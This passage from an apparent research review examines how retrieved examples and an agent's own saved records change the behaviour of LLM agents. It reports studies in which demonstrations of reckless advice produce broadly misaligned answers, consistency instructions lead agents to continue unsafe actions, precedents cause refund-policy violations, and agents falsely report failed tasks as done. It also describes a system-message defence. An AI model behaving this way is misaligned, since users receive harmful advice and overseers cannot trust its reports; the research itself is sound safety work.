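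Simple word matching also did well when Tang and colleagues tested ways of choosing examples for classifying software requirements. They compared random choice, similarity of vectors from an encoder, and TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. TF-IDF gave the best results for six of the seven models. However, both studies concern classification, where an example is a sentence with a label, while agents need examples of how to carry out a whole task.

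### What a retrieved trajectory adds for an agent

Gupta and colleagues ran the most informative comparison for agents. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as email, payments and shopping, that the agent operates by writing code. A task counts as solved only if automatic checks show that the agent made every required change and no others. GPT-4o first worked through a set of training tasks, and the 141 trajectories that passed the checks became the example store. The same model then attempted 168 new tasks with different examples in its prompt.

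| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Solved in repeated runs | All three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, hand-written trajectory | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One random trajectory from the store | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar trajectory | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two similar trajectories, ranked separately | 64.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
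| Two similar trajectories, chosen as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Showing the agent the most similar trajectory raised success by 29 points over showing no example, but similarity itself accounted for only 5.1 of those points. A fixed, hand-written example provided 15.5, and a random trajectory that the model had produced itself added another 8.3. The most similar trajectory therefore beat the fixed example by 13.4 points based on the paper's table, although its introduction gives the difference as 16. Similarity had a larger effect on consistency, raising the share of tasks solved in repeated runs by 13.6 points.

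In a counterfactual replay, removing the only trajectory from the prompt tests whether the agent needed an example at all, and on AppWorld it often did. Replacing the trajectory with another one tests whether that record's content mattered, which it did less often. An auditor who only removes records may therefore blame a record for an outcome that almost any other record would also have produced.

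Gupta and colleagues also compared examples of different lengths. Whole trajectories worked best but are expensive, and adding a second one raised the cost per task by 40%. Examples of subtasks are shorter. To use them, the agent first splits its task into parts, about six on average, and retrieves a trajectory of a similar part for each. This needs less text, but the agent solved fewer tasks than one that worked step by step, probably because it had to plan before it had seen anything in the apps. The shortest examples, the snippets of one or two steps, added little cost and generally helped, but adding them to a prompt that already had two well-chosen trajectories left the success rate unchanged at 65.8%.

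The last two rows of the table differ in how the software picked the pair of trajectories. Ranking scores every stored task separately and takes the top two. If the new task is to split a dinner bill and email the receipt, both examples may be about splitting bills. Set selection looks for a combination that covers the whole request, so it would tend to pick one example about bills and one about email. With set selection, the gain in tasks solved was under 1 point, but the agent solved all three variants of a task more often. Whether an example reaches the prompt under set selection depends on the other examples chosen, so a new example can displace an old one whose similarity to the request hasn't changed.

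Examples also helped with apps that appeared nowhere in the store. On a harder set of tasks involving such apps, GPT-4o solved 38.7% with two selected trajectories and 33.6% with the fixed one. The agent could not have learned from the trajectories which functions to call, so it must have learned something more general about how to proceed.

### When the match decides the outcome

The choice of example had a far larger effect in experiments by Ferraz and colleagues. They divided the task types in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, into an easy and a hard group. Ministral 3 8B, with its weights unchanged, then attempted the hard tasks using example trajectories from different stores. It solved none of them without examples.

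| Trajectories in the store | 1 retrieved | 2 retrieved | 4 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task types only | 5.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Hard task types only | 33.9% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Both | 33.9% | 48.1% | 65.0% |

With four retrieved trajectories, the same model solved either 7% or 63% of the same tasks, depending on what the store contained. All the trajectories came from a scripted expert, and some recorded its failed attempts. This model could do very little in ALFWorld without examples, and its instructions gave only general templates for actions, so it had to learn even basic conventions from the trajectories. GPT-4o, by contrast, could already solve a third of the AppWorld tasks unaided. The choice of examples probably matters most when the model knows little about its environment and only some records contain the information it needs.

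With four trajectories from the combined store, retrieving again before every action lowered success on hard tasks from 65.0% to 55.7% but raised it on easy ones. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the agent becomes less stable when it loses the examples that guided its earlier actions.

They also trained models to use retrieved trajectories by adjusting a small set of additional weights. They trained the models only on easy tasks and tested them on hard ones. They trained two versions of each model, one with retrieved trajectories in its training prompts and one without. All figures below are for hard ALFWorld tasks.

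| Model | Trained without examples, tested without | Trained without examples, tested with | Trained and tested with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |

Gemma gained almost nothing from the trajectories until it was trained with them, after which it solved nearly three quarters of the tasks. The benefit was smaller in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where Ministral reached 42.2% and Gemma did not improve. Gemma's gain after training shows that following examples is partly a trained skill, so a given change to the store will probably have a larger effect on what agents do as developers train them to make better use of memory.

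### When correct examples do harm

A correct example can still lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of example i as

usefulness(i) = error rate without i − error rate with i

which is a leave-one-out score that uses errors instead of changes in output. It is negative when the example does harm. Its value depends on the questions the model has to answer and on the other examples in the prompt, whereas correctness depends only on the example itself.

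In Qiu and colleagues' main experiment, models judged whether sentences were positive or negative after seeing 32 correct examples. The researchers replaced some or all of these with versions that reversed the meaning, and updated the labels so that every example was still correct. For instance, "I can say … that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. When all 32 examples were altered, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less, so the models had not simply lost track of the task. The researchers think the models learned to reverse the apparent meaning and wrongly did so on ordinary sentences.

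The largest models in two recent families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, were almost unaffected. The same was broadly true in a logic-puzzle test that added irrelevant facts to the examples and shuffled their premises. On hard puzzles, these changes lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. Larger models seem better at recognising which features of an example apply to the current case.

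A similarity search would not filter out such examples, because the altered film reviews had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals. The position of the altered examples in the prompt also mattered, but the worst position differed between models. With 24 of the 32 examples altered, Llama 2 7B did worst when these were in the middle (74.8%) or at the end (77.6%), compared with 88.2% when they were scattered at random. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they were at the beginning, with 83.4% compared with 94.9%. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the example nearest the request had the most influence.

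A store of refund examples could develop this problem without anyone making a mistake. Staff may save only unusual cases, such as claims where the customer caused the fault, and correctly refuse them all. An agent that retrieves several of these might then refuse an ordinary claim about a leaking kettle.

Adding more correct examples can also make a model perform worse. Tang and colleagues increased the number of examples from 0 to 160 while seven models sorted software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program must do, and all others. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start. The software added the most similar examples first, so larger prompts also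 contained less relevant ones. The declines could therefore be due to the number of examples, their lower relevance, or both.

Ferraz and colleagues found a comparable decline among agents. On hard ScienceWorld tasks, when trajectories were retrieved only from other hard tasks, Ministral's success rate fell from 18.0% with one trajectory to 15.4% with two and 13.0% with four. Raising k to give an agent more experience may make it less capable, and also makes any single bad record more likely to reach the prompt.

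### Whether reasoning models still need examples

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, often without being prompted to. Worked solutions may be redundant for them, or even hinder them. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, studied an early stage of this change in three 2024 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of school maths problems without examples and at most 74.2% with worked solutions from the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model that often gave an answer before working it out, improved from 67.3% to 80.3%.

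The style of the examples explains much of Mathstral's loss. When Mathstral was given worked solutions it had written itself, it scored up to 83.6%, almost the same as with no examples. Gupta and colleagues' agent likewise did better with its own past trajectories than with a hand-written one. These results suggest that an agent's own records may be especially easy for it to follow.

Pushkin and colleagues also show how easily researchers can mistake formatting for ability when they test a model. With one example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0% when the software looked for answers in the dataset's notation, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt extracted the number from the same solutions. With sixteen examples, the two scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. The added examples raised the first score by teaching the model where to put its answer, not by improving its arithmetic. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*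 (2025) similarly concludes that worked examples mainly align a strong model's output with the expected format. For an agent, format is part of the behaviour, because a refund command with its fields in the wrong place does not issue a refund.

Models trained to reason can lose accuracy when given examples. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families attempted competition maths and graduate-level science questions after seeing solutions to relevant problems. One example lowered accuracy on the maths problems by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about absurd variations on the real world, DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered every question correctly without examples and 88% to 98% of them correctly with examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. It reports that examples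 can limit how long a model reasons, so its tests on harder problems use none.

The pattern varies even among recent models. On the hard logic puzzles in Qiu and colleagues' study, ordinary examples raised Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy from 82.0% to 87.1% and lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 87.3% to 85.9%. A reasoning model that does worse with examples is still responding to them, and an agent built on it could still change its actions when the store changes.

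Examples seem more useful when the model has to work out how an unfamiliar environment operates. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid and showed models a walk from one fruit to the next. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each example used a different arrangement of fruits, so the models could not copy an answer, but accuracy still rose with more examples. The researchers could read the grid's layout from the models' internal activity equally well with and without examples, but the models used it more in their answers when they had seen examples.

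Matsutani and colleagues found the same benefit in a test where web agents had to choose the next action on a page. They drew the examples at random from websites other than the one in the test, but the models still chose the right action more often than without examples. A stored record can therefore change what an agent does on a site that does not appear in the record, and an auditor who looks only for records about the same site could miss it.

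## Controlled tests of whether narrow examples change general conduct

In the web test by Matsutani and colleagues, examples from some websites helped models choose actions on other sites. Harmful behavior might transfer just as widely. An agent that retrieves examples of reckless investment advice may well give more of it, but it could also start answering questions about loneliness or philosophy as if its values had changed. An auditor would then have to consider records on subjects unrelated to the action under review.

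### From fine-tuning to prompts

Researchers first saw narrow examples change a model's general conduct after fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks...* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to coding, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow undesirable behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

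The effect differs from a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did not show the same change in general conduct. The effect also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

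According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the effect did not appear with in-context learning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues later found it with examples in the prompt. Afonin's group attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions that prioritized the context made it stronger. But prompts in this earlier work put the harmful answers in repeated prompt-response pairs, then left a slot for the model's own response. The model therefore read harmful text in a layout that also encouraged it to write more. Liu and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of the harmful text from that of the layout.

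### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

The researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight harmful answers that gave reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. They used ten separate sets for each subject and presented each set in two formats. In the demonstration format, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with an open slot. In the document format, the same answers appeared word for word as snippets to consult, without the questions. The model answered 64 questions for each set in each format, which gave 640 answers per subject and format.

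Some of the 64 questions touch on money or physical risk, so a reckless answer to one of them might not show that the effect had spread beyond the topic of the examples. A stricter set of 35 questions excludes any close to finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality or acute vulnerability.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave every answer an alignment score a and a coherence score h, both from 0 to 100. The scoring rule is

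misaligned = 1 if h ≥ 50 and a < 30, otherwise 0

and the reported rate is the average over all answers. Incoherent answers count as 0 but remain in the total, so a presentation that produces more nonsense cannot get a higher rate simply because fewer answers are left to count.

| Advice shown | Questions | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
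| Finance | Strict 35 | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |
| Extreme sports | Strict 35 | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 |

The gap barely shrinks on the strict questions, so the effect extends well beyond the subject of the examples. In one case, a person who had moved abroad and felt isolated asked for advice. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning some of the language and finding a community.

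For both subjects, all ten sets produced a gap in the same direction, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. If presentation made no difference, the chance of all ten gaps pointing the same way would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. On the strict set, however, demonstrations raised the rate for only 21 of the 35 questions with finance examples and 22 with sports examples.

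Because a model had scored the answers, Liu and colleagues also had two people label 320 of them without knowing whether each answer followed demonstrations or documents. The two disagreed on six, and a third person settled those. By the human labels, 31.3% of the finance answers and 26.3% of the sports answers were misaligned after demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents.

### What makes the model continue

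The two presentations differ in several ways at once, including their layout and the open slot at the end. To find out which differences matter, the researchers presented one set of financial answers in eight ways, including these:

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with an open slot | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
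| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in that style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label attributed the answers to someone else or marked them as examples of what not to do. Documents were harmless by default but had the largest effect once the prompt included an instruction to continue in their style. These results are evidence that continuation framing matters, and they suggest that in the refund shop, the heading above the retrieved cases could matter as much as the cases.

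The instruction to continue was not enough on its own to produce misaligned answers either. Liu and colleagues wrote safe advice on the same subjects, matched it in length to the harmful advice, and gave the model the same instruction. None of its answers to the strict questions were misaligned. With harmful advice and the instruction, 54.3% were misaligned for each of the two subjects. With harmful advice alone, the figures were 0% and 1.4%.

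In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from harmful human-written documents reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not.

Where a text appears to come from can also change the result. In a further test, Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the results of tool calls, where many agents receive retrieved text. They also varied whether the last user message told the model to continue the earlier pattern.

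| Model and advice | Assistant history, neutral | Assistant history, continue | Tool history, neutral | Tool history, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction wherever the answers came from, while Grok largely ignored it when they came from tool results. The difference in Grok was large but narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.094 and 0.063). In both models, harmful answers in the assistant's own history had little effect without the instruction. A saved list of retrieved records is therefore not enough for an auditor, who also needs to know which type of message contained each record and what instructions the surrounding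 text gave for using it.

These rates may be too low. In a second human check, a rater reviewed 80 answers from the later experiments, a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. The rater confirmed all 14 answers that the judge had labeled misaligned and found 20 more. The sample included 11 Gemini answers from the "continue" conditions, and the rater labeled all of them misaligned, while the judge labeled only 2. The rater found no misaligned answers among those sampled from neutral conditions, so the contrast with those conditions holds, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

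### Models that showed no effect

Many other models did not respond to the demonstrations as Gemini did. Besides harmful advice, Liu and colleagues used examples that stated common misconceptions. With these, Gemini's rate was about 16% for demonstrations and under 1% for documents. Results for the other commercial models were:

| Model | Examples | Demonstrations | Documents | Answers per rate |
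|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0.0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | Misconceptions | 12.5% | 0.0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Misconceptions | 6.2% | 0.0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | Either | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Either | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | Either | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |

The zeros come from a short screening test. With no misaligned answers out of 32, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the test rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one as small as Kimi's. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the judge, so it scored its own answers.

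Open Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters also showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples. Most of the models refused or became incoherent. The highest rate was 9.6%, for Qwen3-32B with 128 sports demonstrations, compared with 7.7% for documents in the same model.

More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini. The rate was about 40% with two, four or eight examples of financial advice and fell to 8% with 64, as the model refused more often. The examples all came from one collection, so the decline could also be due to which ones the researchers added. Two examples were still enough to produce the effect, and agents commonly retrieve about that many.

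### When a retriever supplies the text

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose what the model saw. For another test, they built a collection of documents, half harmful and half safe, and had a retriever return the eight best matches for each question. Harmful documents made up 26% of the results for finance questions and 46% for sports questions. Gemini then received the same eight documents, presented either as evidence or as behaviour to continue.

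The framing clearly affected answers to questions about the same subject as the documents. When the documents were framed as evidence, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of sports answers were unsafe, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% under continuation framing.

Transfer to general questions was weak. With retrieved financial documents and continuation framing, 7 of 154 coherent answers on the 64-question set were misaligned, compared with none of 220 under neutral framing. The difference was not statistically significant (corrected p = 0.25). A small sports check found a much higher rate, 11 of 22 coherent answers, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. The safe documents among the eight may have diluted the harmful pattern. For a store with both good and bad records, the evidence for on-topic harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a general change in conduct.

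### A system message that marks text as evidence

Liu and colleagues also tested a simple countermeasure on Gemini. They used user messages that contained the harmful answers and an instruction to continue them, given either directly or with a false claim of authority. They then added a system message labeling this material as untrusted evidence, without changing the user message.

| Advice and type of instruction | Without system message | With system message |
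|---|---|---|
| Finance, direct | 53.3% | 0 of 105 |
| Finance, false authority | 40.0% | 0 of 105 |
| Sports, direct | 49.5% | 0 of 105 |
| Sports, false authority | 56.2% | 0 of 105 |

The model could still use information from the marked text. In a separate check, it had to report a code that appeared only in that text, and it was correct in all 64 cases for each protected condition.

The researchers do not present this as a general defence. The system message changes two things at once, because it both labels the source of the text and outranks the user's instruction. The researchers tried only fixed attacks, not ones that an attacker refines after seeing the defence or spreads over several turns. A result of zero out of 105 is also consistent with a true rate of up to 3.5%.

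An example store is meant to give the agent behaviour to follow. Marking every record as mere evidence might stop a bad refund decision from spreading, but it could also prevent the agent from learning from good ones. The message suits retrieved documents and tool results better than demonstrations.

Other work also suggests that system-level text can stabilise an agent. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a system-level anchor kept an agent's assigned persona robust. After the researchers removed the anchor, the conversation history sometimes sustained the persona and sometimes destabilised it.

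### Changed values or ordinary instruction following

Much of this evidence can be explained more simply by instruction following than by a change in the model's values, which the term "emergent misalignment" suggests. A model that does as it is told will give harmful or safe answers to match the ones it is told to continue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts this pattern. They also found that a written description of a misaligned persona, without any examples, led to misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version.

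The original 30-point gap is harder to explain this way, since those demonstrations came with no instruction to imitate them. But asking the model for another answer after eight reckless ones may work as an implicit instruction. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the model would infer what kind of assistant wrote the earlier answers and then write as that assistant would. That would be role-play, and it would stop in a new prompt without the examples.

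Liu and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside gpt-oss-20B, an open model, that was associated with continuing harmful content. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed behaviour no more reliably than doing the same to control patterns, so the internal evidence did not settle the question.

Fine-tuning studies may be a poor guide to the effects of retrieved examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models were more misaligned on questions that resembled their training data (the average correlation between distance from that data and harmfulness was −0.73). Models that were only prompted to adopt an evil persona showed no such trend. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while identifying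 as aligned AI systems, so harmful conduct after fine-tuning does not always come with a changed self-description.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers from fine-tuned models with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, after which 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Noise of this size cannot easily explain Gemini's gap, which human raters confirmed, but it could explain a result as small as Kimi's.

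### Refusals, unsafe histories and correct precedents

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested whether examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests make a model more willing to help with harmful ones. When the prompt also contained examples of harmful compliance, adding harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B refuse more often, made GPT-OSS-20B refuse slightly less often, and had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Gemma complied about 35 percentage points more often when the harmful examples came last than when they came first.

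Every example response also began with a fixed phrase. When the phrase was neutral, Llama copied it in 86.9% of its refusals, adopting the examples' wording while rejecting their conduct. Shared wording between a stored record and an agent's output is therefore weak evidence that the record determined the decision.

Newer models also differ in how much context affects their refusals. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added ordinary statements about the user's purpose to cybersecurity requests. One such statement lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of correct refusals from 54.5% to 20.8% but hardly changed GPT-6.1 Sol's. The statements were not examples, so this is only indirect evidence about the effects of examples.

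GPT-5.5 showed no effect in the study by Liu and colleagues but a large one in *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026). *History Anchors* tested 17 models on 100 scenarios in which the agent had already taken three harmful actions and had to choose its next action from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe action. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose unsafe actions in 96% and 91% of scenarios, respectively. With the same sentence but a history of safe actions, no model chose unsafe actions in more than 8% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose them in 76% of scenarios even without the sentence, although this fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order.

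These choices continued the same course of action, so they are not evidence of a general change in values. The study also used short histories written by its author and turned off extended reasoning where possible. But it shows that a model can resist a bad history by default and still follow it when the developer instructs it to be consistent, as a developer plausibly might with an agent that works from precedents.

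A correct earlier decision can lead an agent to break a rule later. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave 13 open models queues of ten requests, such as refunds that need a manager's approval above a certain amount. The seventh request lacked the approval it needed. The third was either an ordinary request or one similar to the seventh that did have approval, so granting it was correct. In the worst-affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, this correct precedent raised the violation rate on the seventh request from 5.5% to 52.9%. The rate rose from 0.5% to 23.4% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0% to 1.1% in Qwen3.8-27B. These figures come from the settings where each model showed the largest effect, and in two of the 13 models the increase could be due to chance.

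The evidence suggests a narrow carry-over from one case to the next. When Tian and colleagues edited the history so that the agent had skipped the approved request, the agent became more likely to skip the unapproved one. The same edit to an ordinary request had only about a fifth of the effect. Most of the models they asked for a verdict before acting wrote that the forbidden request was allowed, so these models misjudged the case rather than knowingly breaking the rule. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect.

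The precedents in this study came from the same session, but a retriever that ranks by similarity could easily supply one like them. An auditor searching the store for mistaken or planted records would then find nothing wrong with the record that influenced the agent.

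## Tests of agents that learn from their own records

When an agent saves its own decisions, they can become precedents for later ones. A refund agent that wrongly pays a late claim may later retrieve that case, pay a similar claim and save that result too. Its behaviour then changes even though no one has tampered with its memory. Researchers study this by running an agent through a long series of tasks, letting it save records as it works, and comparing rules for which records it keeps.

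### Three agents and four rules for adding records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, did this with three agents, using GPT-4o-mini for most runs. The agents do different work and retrieve records in different ways:

| Agent | Task | Records retrieved | How it compares tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code that answers a clinician's question from hospital records | 4 | Cosine similarity between the questions |
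| AgentDriver | Predict a car's path over the next three seconds | 1 | Distance between the cars' states, goals and recent paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Name the type of attack in network traffic, out of 34 | 3 | Average relative difference between traffic features |

Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under each of four rules for saving results. Under the first rule, the set of records stays fixed. Under the second, the agent saves every task with its result. Under the third, a language model decides which results are good enough to save. For EHRAgent, this decision rests only on the agent's own signal that the task is finished. Under the fourth, software compares each result with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a strict human reviewer.

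The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Model decides | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

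Two of the agents did worse when they added every record to the store than when the store stayed fixed, while strict selection more than doubled EHRAgent's accuracy. The rule for adding records mattered much less for the network agent, whose results with a fixed store and with every record added differed by 3 cases in 1,200.

The model judging EHRAgent's results approved about 1,780 of them for saving, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the saved answers must have been wrong. The agent was still nearly twice as accurate as it was with the fixed store. A record with a wrong answer can apparently help, perhaps because its code shows how to query the database.

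Strict selection requires knowing the correct answer, which a deployed agent does not have when it finishes a task. A company that wanted similar results would need human reviewers or some other reliable check on the agent's work.

### Measuring experience-following

For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the new task was to the retrieved record's task (input similarity) and how similar the agent's new output was to the record's output (output similarity). For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a tool that detects plagiarism in code. They then plotted the running averages of both over the whole series of tasks. As the stores of records grew, the agents retrieved records of more similar tasks, and their outputs also became more similar to the retrieved ones. Xiong and colleagues called this pattern experience-following.

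The plots have two weaknesses. Running averages change slowly, so two of them that both rise as the store fills can look closely linked even if the relation on individual tasks is loose. The definition for the driving agent is also odd. It gives output similarity as

exp( −|v₁ − v₂|² )

where v₁ is the path the agent predicted and v₂ is the correct path, not the path in the retrieved record. If this description is accurate, the driving plot shows how accurate the agent was and not how closely it followed its memory.

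### Copying, or similar answers to similar tasks

Even a perfect correlation would not prove that agents copy. Two questions about the average length of a hospital stay need nearly the same code, so an agent that ignored its memory would also give similar outputs on similar tasks. To distinguish copying from the effect of similar tasks, an experimenter has to change the record's contents while keeping the task the same.

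Xiong and colleagues did this with the driving agent. For each rule for saving records, they compared the original run with a second run in which the agent retrieved the same records for each task, but with correct paths instead of the saved ones. The agent initially did better with the corrected records. When it had saved everything, or let a model decide what to save, the gap widened over the run. Under strict selection, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the corrected ones. Because both runs used the same tasks and retrieved the same situations, the difference must come from the saved paths. In another test, they added random errors to the paths in the initial store, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks even though the agent saved nothing new.

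These tests show that the content of a record affects the result, but they cover only driving and measure success, not resemblance. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In the experiment, an agent used a tool, such as a task list, to complete one request and then received a second request of the same kind. For some agents, the tool changed between the two requests without notice. For example, priority 1 might have meant the most urgent task before the change and the least urgent after it.

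In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of permitted numbers but not their meaning. Agents with no earlier task got the second request right 63% of the time, because they often guessed the meaning correctly. Agents with experience of the current version were right every time. Those with experience of the other version were right only 23% of the time, and all of them began by using that version's meaning. This is strong evidence of copying, because the agents repeated the earlier answer even though the similar new task had a different right answer.

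Even with full documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks, compared with 88% to 100% for agents without experience. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. In the main tests, the earlier request was part of the same conversation. Xu and colleagues found the same failure with memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills, and it got worse as the number of earlier tasks increased.

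The agents also failed to notice their mistakes. When they had full documentation, they told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. An agent that decides for itself what to save would probably have stored these failures as successes.

### How errors spread, and what deletion can repair

A simple calculation shows what happens when an agent learns from records of uneven quality. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when it retrieves a correct record and 30% of the time when it retrieves a wrong one. If p is the share of correct records, then

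accuracy = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

Suppose also that the agent always retrieves from the latest generation of records. If it starts with only correct records and saves everything, the next three generations are 90%, 84% and about 80% correct. Xiong and colleagues call this process *error propagation*. The decline stops at 75%, where new records are as good as the ones they came from. A judge that catches half of the wrong results would keep accuracy at about 85%, and a perfect judge would keep it at 90%.

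Deleting bad records can undo some of the damage. Xiong and colleagues' main rule removes a record that has a poor history. If the agent has retrieved a record f times, and u₁ to u_f are the scores for the tasks on which it did so, the software deletes the record when

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

provided that f has reached a minimum, which was five in these experiments. With strict checking, β was 0.7 for EHRAgent, so a record had to go if 70% or fewer of its tasks succeeded.

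| Agent | Strict checks, no deletion | Strict checks, deletion | Model decides, no deletion | Model decides, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| AgentDriver | 50.9% | 51.8% | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 63.3% | 67.7% | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the checks were reliable, but unreliable checks could also remove good records. Record stores can be made much smaller without much loss. When Xiong and colleagues combined this deletion rule with one that targets rarely retrieved records, EHRAgent kept only 248 records and reached 42.9% accuracy under strict checks.

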